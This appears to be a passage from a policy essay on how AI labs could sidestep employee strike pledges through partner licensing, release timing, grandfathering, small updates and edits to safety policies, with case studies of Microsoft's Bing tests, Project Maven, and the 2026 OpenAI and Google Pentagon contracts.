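| A customer runs it on its own machines | The customer, for its own staff | The lab |
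| Another company licenses the technology and hires the team that built it | The team's new employer | The new employer for those who moved, the lab for the rest |

The first arrangement is the easiest to deal with. Google DeepMind's staff build Gemini, Google sells it, and Alphabet owns both. If DeepMind staff signed a pledge about "the company", management could say that this meant only DeepMind. Naming the parent and every company it controls would prevent that. It would also be fair, because the parent can give all of them orders, whereas a lab usually has only a contract with its partners and customers, and sometimes a weak one.

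The 200-person clause helps a little, because it counts the people who can use a model no matter who supplies it. But that means signers might have to strike over a launch their employer opposed. It is also unclear whether a model that a partner builds from the lab's weights is still a "version" of the lab's model.

### OpenAI's models at Microsoft

Microsoft licenses OpenAI's technology for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows (Business Today, 2023). In September 2026 it began selling GPT-6 Astra through its Foundry platform, according to *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026).

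In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, but the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models that year through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Wired first reported this in early 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises the report. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the US government could use the service from 2023 under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. OpenAI's policies did not apply to the Azure service, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

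Suppose OpenAI's staff had pledged to stop work "if OpenAI supplies the military". They would have kept working, because Microsoft was the supplier. A pledge to stop "if the military uses our models" would have covered the experiments, but most signers would probably have learned of them from Wired about three years later. Neither account shows that OpenAI arranged the licence to get around its own ban, and a licence that covered so many Microsoft products would be an odd way to do that. In any case, OpenAI removed the blanket ban in January 2024 and later signed its own Pentagon contract.

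Microsoft's tests of Bing in India are more troubling, because Microsoft and OpenAI already had a rule that covered partners. Microsoft says the companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment includes a partner putting an OpenAI model into its own product.

Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that users there seem to have had access to the chatbot months before its strange conversations made headlines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a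 wider launch after it found out. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this in the same article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, saying that the tests used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

Later evidence favours Kokotajlo. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, that Microsoft gave users in India an early ChatGPT model without completing a mandatory safety review. Altman had briefed OpenAI's board for hours without mentioning this. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it as she left the meeting, when an employee asked about "the breach". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, also says Altman did not tell the board.

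Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft then confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but does not quote the company. In May, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026).

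The rule already covered downstream deployment, so better wording would not have helped much. Microsoft apparently did not follow the rule, and few people at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. If OpenAI's staff had pledged to strike over any launch that skipped the review, they would have been striking against OpenAI for something Microsoft did against its advice. They would have had a better case for striking over the wider launch, if the joint board did let it go ahead after learning of the tests.

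*OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post, argues that if OpenAI has to share its models, Microsoft's decisions could determine whether an unsafe one reaches the public, however careful OpenAI is. The author later doubted that Microsoft had full access, because Bing's chatbot did not use the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already improved with human feedback. This suggests another problem for the invented pledge, since a lab could publish an assessment of its own improved version while a partner released a less refined one.

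Microsoft's own safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), applies to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". Signers at OpenAI would want to know whether that includes models Microsoft licenses from OpenAI. Even if it does, they would have no say in how Microsoft applies the framework.

### What Google kept after Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. Google won a contract for it in September 2017 and worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used the contractor to conceal its role. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition that asked the company to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". Several resigned. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. PBS News Hour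 noted that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which had competed for the project, were contenders again.

Google then sold computing to the company that took over its Maven work. At the start of March 2019, The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would continue the work, using Google's basic cloud computing, but not its AI services, for "some workloads". Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the vendor and that the handover fit the company's AI principles. A spokesperson would only repeat the email. Later that month, The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, a defence start-up, but Walker had not named the vendor.

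Google let the contract lapse, as it had promised. It is less clear whether it had given up "warfare technology". A pledge could treat renting out servers as taking part in whatever the customer does with them, but that would make Google's cloud staff answerable for thousands of customers whose work they never see. Excluding basic computing seems reasonable if the lab provides no model and no engineers.

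Google was also investing in start-ups that did similar work. Its venture fund, Gradient Ventures, takes minority stakes in young AI companies and gives them "technical mentorship", according to Google's *Introducing Gradient Ventures*. The Intercept (July 2019) reported that one of these companies, Cogniac, was providing the US Army with software to analyse drone images. Another, CAPE Productions, helped police fly surveillance drones. Internal emails promised the start-ups access to large amounts of Google's training data and visits from senior engineers. Some Google employees thought this got around the company's commitment to vet and disclose its military and police work.

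Google replied that its stakes were small, between $1 million and $10 million each, and that it took no part in running the companies. It said the companies had routine access to publicly available data tools, that no Google engineer was at Cogniac at the time, and that the fund followed Google's AI principles. A trade publication reported on Cogniac's Army work in 2017, before the public knew of Google's role in Maven, so Google can hardly have set that work up in response to the protests. But an engineer who had refused to work on Maven could still have helped a start-up analyse drone footage for the Army. The simplest protection is a promise about the signers' own labour, such as "we will not help any company do this work", because it does not depend on who owns the start-up.

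By 2025 the Pentagon could buy from the labs directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each signed a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million that July, according to contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, describes the companies' engineers as working "in lockstep" with the military. One OpenAI contract document calls for models with "minimal refusal rates", although the Pentagon told The Intercept (2026) that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

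A pledge about "the company" would cover work like this, because the lab's own staff build the prototypes. It might not cover the customer's later use of the finished tools on classified networks. A lab willing to sign such contracts openly doesn't need a middleman. Google told staff in 2026 that it "proudly" works with the military, and current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that protests no longer have the leverage they had over Maven.

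### When the team moves

*The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023) recalls that OpenAI's staff threatened in November 2023 to leave for Microsoft, where they might have formed a new research team under Altman. If those employees had earlier signed a pledge about what "OpenAI" deploys, they could have built the same kind of model at Microsoft without triggering it.

The signers could avoid this by writing "whichever company employs us to build AI models" instead of naming the lab, so that the pledge would move with them. Under the May 2026 proposal, by contrast, signers withdraw when they leave the lab they signed for.

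It would work less well if only part of the team moved. Suppose 500 people at a lab have signed, and a larger company licenses the lab's model and hires the 60 signers who know most about training it. If the new employer releases an unassessed successor, only those 60 have to stop work. They might be essential to the project, but they would be a small minority at a company where nobody else had signed. The other 440 would still be bound by a pledge about a lab that no longer builds large models. They could promise to support the 60, perhaps by refusing to help with the licensed technology, but they could not strike at a company that does not employ them.

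### Counting the people behind a fund

US securities law has a rule about companies that use an intermediary to stay below a threshold. In 2011 a company with more than $10 million in assets had to register its shares and publish regular financial reports once it had 500 holders of record, meaning people or firms on its list of shareholders. A fund normally counted as one holder, however many clients it had. A company with 450 holders could take money from a fund with 1,000 clients and still have only 451 holders.

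Goldman Sachs planned a fund like this in January 2011 for clients who wanted to invest in Facebook, then a private company. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 12g5-1, a company that knows, or has reason to know, that such a fund is being used mainly to get around the registration requirement must count each of the fund's investors as a holder. Goldman soon restricted its offer to investors outside the United States, saying that the intense press coverage might be inconsistent with US rules on private share sales. The commission never publicly ruled on whether the fund's main purpose was to keep Facebook's number of holders down.

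Signers could borrow the rule:

> A partner's release counts as the company's if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the main purpose of the arrangement is to avoid this pledge.

The phrase "has reason to know" is valuable because signers would not need the lab to admit its purpose. If the lab set up a new company a week before launch and gave it the lab's own engineers and servers, most people would conclude that it did so to avoid the pledge. But the clause would not cover a partner with a real business of its own. Microsoft had its own products and customers, so nobody could easily show that the main purpose of its licence was to avoid a pledge. A clause based on purpose would miss most of the partner deals that labs make.

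### Following the work

US labour law generally forbids a union from picketing a neutral company to pressure an employer it has a dispute with. But under the "ally doctrine", a company stops being neutral if it takes on the strikers' work by arrangement with their employer. In *Douds v. Metropolitan Federation of Architects* (1948), engineers at the firm Ebasco had gone on strike, and Ebasco sent more of its work, including unfinished jobs, to a subcontractor. The union picketed the subcontractor, and a federal judge refused to stop the picketing.

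A federal appeals court took the idea further in a 1955 case about Royal Typewriter. Royal's repair staff were on strike, so the company told customers to hire independent repair shops and send Royal the bill. The shops had no contract with Royal, but they were knowingly doing the strikers' work and Royal was paying for it, so the court allowed the union to picket them. Under the doctrine, ally status depends on whose work a company does and who pays for it, so separate ownership does not protect the company.

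Google's successor on Maven would probably not have counted as an ally, even if Google's engineers had been on strike. Google's contract was ending, and Google was not paying the successor to meet Google's obligations. The successor was paying Google for computing. The result would have been different if Google had kept the contract and paid a subcontractor to label the images while its own engineers refused.

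The doctrine helps signers mainly after a strike begins. If a lab's staff stop work on a training run and the lab pays a partner to finish it, the staff could treat the partner as part of the dispute and ask its employees to refuse the work, though the doctrine would not require those employees to agree. It also would not cover a partner that launches a model for its own benefit, as Microsoft did with Bing, when nobody at the lab is on strike.

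### A clause covering partners

A broader clause would not depend on purpose or on a strike already under way:

> "The company" includes its affiliates, its licensees and anyone to whom it has given the model's weights.

The main fault of a line that follows work to partners is that the signers could punish their employer for someone else's decision. Suppose a cloud partner would gain 100 by releasing a model early, and the lab's staff are certain to walk out if it does. The lab would lose 300 from the walkout, while the partner would lose only 60 from delays to later models. The partner would still gain 40 overall, so it would release the model, and the lab would bear most of the loss. A licensee that competed with the lab might even welcome the walkout.

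One argument for accepting this is that a lab facing the loss of 300 employees would try hard to get a veto over releases into its next licence, which is what the signers want. But it could not rewrite the licences it had already signed.

The obvious compromise is to count only releases that the lab had the power to stop. Unfortunately, this would reward a lab for giving that power away. It could sign a licence that left every release decision to the partner, then say truthfully that it had no control over the launch. The trigger should therefore apply when the lab hands the model over, since the lab does control that:

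> The company also deploys a model when it gives another organisation the weights, or the right to offer the model to others, unless a contract forbids any use except testing until the assessment is published. If the other organisation breaks the contract, the company has 30 days to stop supplying it.

The table compares the two clauses for a model above 10^27 FLOP with no published assessment.

| What happens | Broad clause | Handover clause |
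|---|---|---|
| A cloud partner launches the model under a licence that lets it decide when | Strike at the launch | Strike at the handover, perhaps months earlier |
| A partner launches in breach of its contract | Strike at the launch | Strike only if the lab is still supplying it after 30 days |
| A customer gets the weights for its own staff to use | Strike when they start using it | Strike at the handover |
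| A government institute gets the weights for testing only | Perhaps, if testing counts as use | No strike |
| A start-up in which the lab owns 5% releases its own model | No strike | No strike |
| A thief copies the weights and publishes them | No strike, since the lab did not give them | No strike |

The handover clause gives the company time to respond before the public can use the model. It also works fairly well for older licences. If a licence obliges the lab to share each new model with a partner, the lab can avoid a strike by having the assessment published before the handover. That would be harder if the partner is entitled to early versions during training.

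The 30-day deadline is a compromise between striking on the first day, which would punish a lab that was trying to cut the partner off, and setting no deadline, which would let the lab complain and do nothing. A partner could still do a lot of harm in 30 days, and the lab cannot take back weights the partner has already copied. If an old licence forbids the lab from cutting off supply, the signers would be asking their employer to break a contract, and some would probably refuse to strike over that.

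Signers would also have to know what the contracts say. The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's contracts with the four labs, and many of the documents arrived heavily redacted. Before each handover, staff could ask the company to confirm in writing that the contract restricts use until the assessment is out, and treat a refusal as if there were no restriction. The confirmation could be false, but it would give outside assessors a specific claim to check.

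## Whether timing can defeat the line

The company decides when to train its models, when to release them and when to tell anyone. The invented pledge contains only one date, 1 January 2029, so management has a lot of freedom over timing.

### Acting before the start or after the end

Suppose employees circulate a draft of the pledge in March 2027 and publish it with signatures in June. Management sees the draft and releases an unassessed model above 10^27 FLOP in May. If "deploys" means launching a model, the company deployed this one before anyone had made the pledge. If it also means keeping a model available, the signers would have to strike on the day they signed, and few people would agree to that.

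Lawmakers often give existing products extra time to comply with new rules, which is known as grandfathering. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The extra time makes some sense because a provider may no longer have full information about the data behind an old model. The Commission does not expect the provider to retrain the model if that is impossible, but the provider must disclose and justify any gaps in the information.

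OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Launching it six days earlier would have given the company the extra two years to comply. This is only weak evidence that labs ignore such deadlines when timing launches, because the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year and OpenAI had little to lose at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained in December that neither OpenAI nor Google had published a meaningful summary of the training data for its newest models, which the Act requires.

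Model updates complicate grandfathering. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* says that a modified model gets the extra time if both it and the original reached the market before the cut-off, but not if both came later. Because the Commission treats a provider's own updates as part of the same model, a lab could perhaps keep improving a model released in July 2025 for two years under the later deadline.

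US air pollution rules allow less of a rush. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new emission limits for gas turbines on 13 December 2024 and finalised them 13 months later. The limits apply to any turbine whose construction began after the date of the proposal, according to the Federal Register (2026), so nobody could escape them by starting work in between. The rule does not penalise anything that owners did before it took effect. Signers could copy this:

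> The pledge covers any model the company releases after 1 March 2027, the date of our first draft. If the company released a covered model before we signed, it has 90 days to publish an assessment.

At the other end, the pledge could also cover releases until 1 January 2030 of models whose pretraining began before 2029. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the company, an assessment costs 15, and each month of waiting costs 6. A company that finishes a model at the start of November 2028 would lose 12 by waiting for the original expiry date of 1 January 2029, slightly less than the assessment would cost. Waiting until 2030 would cost it 84, so it would pay for the assessment. But the extension would also bind the signers for another year, and some will have signed because the pledge was due to end.

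### xAI's "temporary" turbines

A company can also call something temporary and then keep it going. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, ran gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre without an air permit. It relied on an exemption for a machine's first 364 days, as Hardiman reported in *XAI removing some turbines in next two months*. The county health department agreed that the turbines needed no permit, citing an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that typically covers things like construction equipment, according to the NAACP, a civil rights group. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the NAACP and other groups appealed.

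In January 2026 the EPA restated its long-held position that such turbines need a permit. By then xAI had placed 27 more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that these were exempt too, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the people suing xAI point out that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long.

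On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Southaven and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's view. The judge accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but said the court was not bound by it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Because xAI had official approval, it is hard to call this a simple case of evasion. The federal position may also change. The EPA's air chief said in March that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centres as mobile (Collins and Boudreau, 2026, *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*).

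The EPA's January rule gives temporary turbines simpler requirements for up to 24 months. If a turbine stays longer, it loses its temporary status for the whole stay, and the owner is liable for the first 24 months as well. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) adds that an owner cannot extend the period by swapping in another temporary turbine or by moving the original to another part of the site.

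Signers who want to allow short previews could use the same idea:

> A preview that lasts more than 60 days counts as a deployment from its first day. A new preview of the same model does not restart the count.

A look-back is more useful to someone who can impose fines. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which comes to about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. Employees cannot strike retroactively for the previous 60 days. They could promise to stop work for at least as long as the preview had lasted, but they would lose two months' pay themselves.

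### Steps too small to strike over

xAI began at Southaven with 18 turbines in August 2025. It had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July, and it gave the state no notice before adding more, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The regulator said that xAI did not have to. When Mississippi Today asked whether there was any limit, the regulator said it was "evaluating the situation".

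The 12-month limit applied to each turbine separately, so every addition extended how long the plant as a whole could run. Under the schedule the state set in July, the newest turbines can run until 14 July 2027, nearly two years after the first ones arrived. The state also let 13 turbines stay beyond 12 months, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems had delayed the 41 permanent turbines that are to replace the temporary ones. It said it was rapidly removing the temporary turbines as permanent power became available.

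A lab could build up its user base in the same way. The clause proposed earlier counts a model as deployed when more than 200 outsiders can use it. A company could give 150 engineers at one customer access for a month, then 150 at another customer the next month. After a year, 1,800 people would have used the model, but never more than 150 at once. Counting everyone who has had access in the past 12 months would fix this, much as US law adds up layoffs over time. A company could still admit 190 people a year, but a model with so few users would hardly be a product.

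Small updates are harder to handle. Suppose the company publishes an assessment of a 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP model in January, then trains it a little more every week, adding 1% of the original compute each time. No single update seems large enough to justify a strike, but by the end of the year the company has added 52%, and the assessors have reviewed none of the added training. The signers could specify that an assessment expires once later training exceeds 10% of the original compute, which would happen in the eleventh week.

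If each assessment took six weeks, the assessors would spend more than half the year on one model. An update that fixed a safety flaw would count against the allowance like any other, so the company might put off the fix. An exception for safety fixes would help, but most updates make a model safer in some respect, so a company could describe them as safety fixes.

### Telling people afterwards

A threat to strike is most useful while management can still call off the release. If the company publishes a model's weights on a Friday evening, thousands of people may have copies by Monday, and no strike will get them back. The signers would still have to stop work, but some would wonder what that could achieve. In the earlier numerical example, an open crossing was worth −50 to the lab when the chance of a walkout was 0.5. If the signers learn of the release late and that halves the chance, the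 crossing is worth 25 and the lab goes ahead.

There is no clear documented case of a frontier lab keeping a release quiet until it was irreversible. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro concealed less, because the release itself was public. The nearest recent case concerns training. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, OpenAI told reporters on 8 September 2026 that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

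Eleven days is a short delay, and OpenAI volunteered the news at a briefing about a mathematical result. OpenAI could also still have stopped. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company had already halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls.

The obvious remedy is to require companies to announce releases in advance. The signers could add this to the pledge by changing its fourth part to "without an independent safety assessment published at least 30 days earlier". The assessment would then serve as the announcement. If engineers were preparing to launch the following week and nobody had published an assessment, the signers would know before the release that the company was about to cross the line.

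The wait would give rivals a month's warning. It could also hold up useful limited releases such as Claude Mythos Preview.

### Changing the rule first

If a pledge cites the company's safety policy, management can move the line by editing that policy. Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, according to its own log (Anthropic, 2026).

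On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning very capable people with inside access whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard.

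Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". At the launch, it also said it was applying the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, because its policy let it use "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". If the model did not strictly need that standard, the old wording might not have prevented the release. One outside critic argued that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before the change, but acknowledged that the company might have met the old wording with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up.

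Critics also faulted Anthropic for releasing Opus 4 before it had publicly defined the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

Anthropic was more open about its timing when it dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. In the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic (2026) said it had chosen to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". Besides the argument about rivals and the ambiguity of its tests, it said governments had been slow to act and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It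 cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic also described a design-around it had turned down. It could have defined the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

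Both changes came at convenient moments. The February rewrite was within weeks of Anthropic's difficult judgement on Claude Opus 4.6. But timing alone does not prove motive. Companies check their rules when a launch is coming, so they tend to find mistakes in them then. It is also better for a company that expects to break a rule to change it openly beforehand than to break it and explain later.

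For a pledge that cites the policy, the motive hardly matters. A company with weak protection against insiders could have been in breach on 13 May and compliant on 14 May without changing its security at all. The signers can prevent this by freezing the text:

> "The safety policy" means the version in force on the day we signed. A later version counts only if most signers accept it.

The second sentence is there because old versions have faults. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Under a strictly frozen pledge, staff might have had to strike over those three days. The pledge would also have excluded later improvements. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request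 outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

### What signers can do without the company

Employees can put whatever they like in their own promise, but they often need the company's records to know whether to act on it.

| Remedy | What signers can decide alone | What they need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models released since the first draft | The start date and the 90 days | Nothing, if the release was public |
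| Cover releases for a year after expiry | The extension | The date when pretraining began |
| Add up users and updates | The limits and the period | User numbers and training records |
| Require an assessment 30 days early | The deadline | Access for the assessors and a launch date |
| Freeze the safety policy | Which version counts | Results from the tests in that version |

The last row may be the hardest. Signers can save a copy of an old policy, but they can't make the company keep running tests it has dropped. They could treat a missing result as a crossing of the line, which would give management a reason to supply it. But they would risk striking over poor record-keeping at a company that had done nothing dangerous.

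Some companies offer part of this voluntarily. In March 2026 Anthropic published rules that let employees ask informally about possible breaches of its safety policy. But the rules apply to whichever version of the policy is current, and Anthropic can change both. A union might get further. If the Google DeepMind staff seeking union recognition in Britain win it, they could bargain for 30 days' notice of major releases. With such an agreement, the company itself would have promised to give notice.

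## Whether employees act when the company says the line was kept

Employees who signed a red line can stop work if they agree that a preview, a partner deal or an edited policy crosses it, whatever the company's lawyers think. The workaround succeeds if they accept the company's account, or if they argue about it until the release is over. No company has yet faced a staff pledge in this situation. But in 2026 OpenAI and Google both went ahead with something that critics, including some of their own employees, thought broke a limit or should have been off limits, and both companies defended their decisions.

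### OpenAI's red lines and its Pentagon contract

OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026 that the Pentagon would use its models on classified networks. Hours earlier, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had collapsed over Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sam Altman said OpenAI had the same two limits and had put them into its agreement. The Pentagon had earlier accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but OpenAI negotiated this contract itself.

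OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines and quotes part of the contract. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

| OpenAI's red line | What the quoted contract language forbids | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", "as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring with some constraint, and data that anyone can buy |
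| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Cases where no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The red lines have no conditions, but each ban in the contract depends on what existing law and policy require. Everything else falls under a general permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

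Purchased data was the most practical gap. Brokers sell records of where people's phones have been and which websites they visit. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. If purchased data does not count as "private information", the contract let the Pentagon run it through OpenAI's models. The same issue had reportedly been the main obstacle in the talks with Anthropic, which wanted a binding promise covering commercial data.

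OpenAI staff gave different accounts of what the contract allowed. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, the head of national security partnerships, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such work, then conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". She still maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but did not answer when Transformer asked where the prohibition appeared.

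OpenAI pointed to safeguards that did not depend on the contract's wording. It said it would run the models in its own cloud with its own safety filters, and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military. It said a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement did not provide for. It also said the contract fixed the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in February, so the government could not gain wider permission by loosening them later. These are real protections if OpenAI can use them. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, asked which part of the contract would prevail if the filters blocked something lawful, and the published extracts do not settle that.

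### An amendment within three days

The deal angered customers as well as staff. EFF, a digital rights group, cited early reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app had risen by nearly 300%. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Altman went back to the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published new language the same day.

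Under the first new sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

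Critics focused on the word "intentionally". Suppose an agency collects a foreign suspect's messages and also picks up messages from 5,000 Americans who wrote to the same address. If an analyst then has the model summarise the whole collection, the government can say that it was watching the foreigner and that the Americans' messages were collected incidentally. EFF points out that US officials have defended surveillance programmes this way for years. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

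"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the Pentagon must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that it must refrain only from surveillance the law already forbids. On the second reading, the promise adds almost nothing, because the government has generally maintained that its surveillance programmes are legal. But the sentence on purchased data makes that reading harder to defend. Although buying location data may be lawful, the Pentagon has now accepted that it must not use such data to deliberately track Americans. So the protesters won something, even if "deliberate" leaves the government another loophole.

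Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would consider compiling files on private citizens from government and commercial databases to be "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. The Intercept also noted that OpenAI had not released the contract, so outsiders could not tell whether it included the promise about the NSA. Mulligan told one questioner on X that she was not obliged to share the language. At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman reportedly said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the agreement.

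Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March, five days after the amendment. The News International's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes her complaint that the announcement "was rushed without the guardrails defined". Some early coverage called her the head of robotics, which The Decoder (2026) later corrected. There is no public record of OpenAI staff collectively stopping work over the Pentagon deal.

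If they had pledged to strike over "mass domestic surveillance", they would have had little to go on. The contract's full text was secret, and any surveillance would happen on classified systems. A trigger that applied when the company signed would have been more useful:

> We will stop work if the company signs a military contract before a lawyer we chose has read all of it and confirmed that it forbids the uses listed here.

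This would mean that the staff's lawyer, rather than Altman, decided whether the word "intentionally" was acceptable. Lawyers could still disagree about the word, but they would argue about it before the signing.

### Google signs despite a letter

More than 560 Google employees published an open letter on Monday 27 April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within hours, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

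The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's gave none. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other parts might weaken the assurances.

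A Google spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supplying AI for national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The company also repeated its view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could point to similar contracts at OpenAI and xAI, and to the Pentagon's response when Anthropic refused such terms. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from its contractors' systems, which gave Google a strong commercial reason to sign, whatever its managers thought of the wording.

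By 4 May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. The 2018 petition against Project Maven drew thousands, and Google let that contract lapse. This time there is no report of Google changing the terms. The researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

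Google had also promised less. Its AI principles had once ruled out weapons and surveillance that broke international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025, so its staff were mostly asking for a limit that the company no longer claimed to have. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced its red lines the day before it published contract language that did not match them, which let critics compare the two.

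Those who objected most strongly acted alone. Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, published *Why I left Google DeepMind* on 15 July. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Her "sick-out" is the only stoppage on record in these disputes. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October, citing both the Pentagon deal and Google's contracts with Israel.

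The campaign for union recognition at DeepMind is the main collective effort to come out of this. In May, 98% of Communication Workers Union members at the company who voted backed the bid, according to Fortune. The "research strike" one worker had mentioned remained a proposal.

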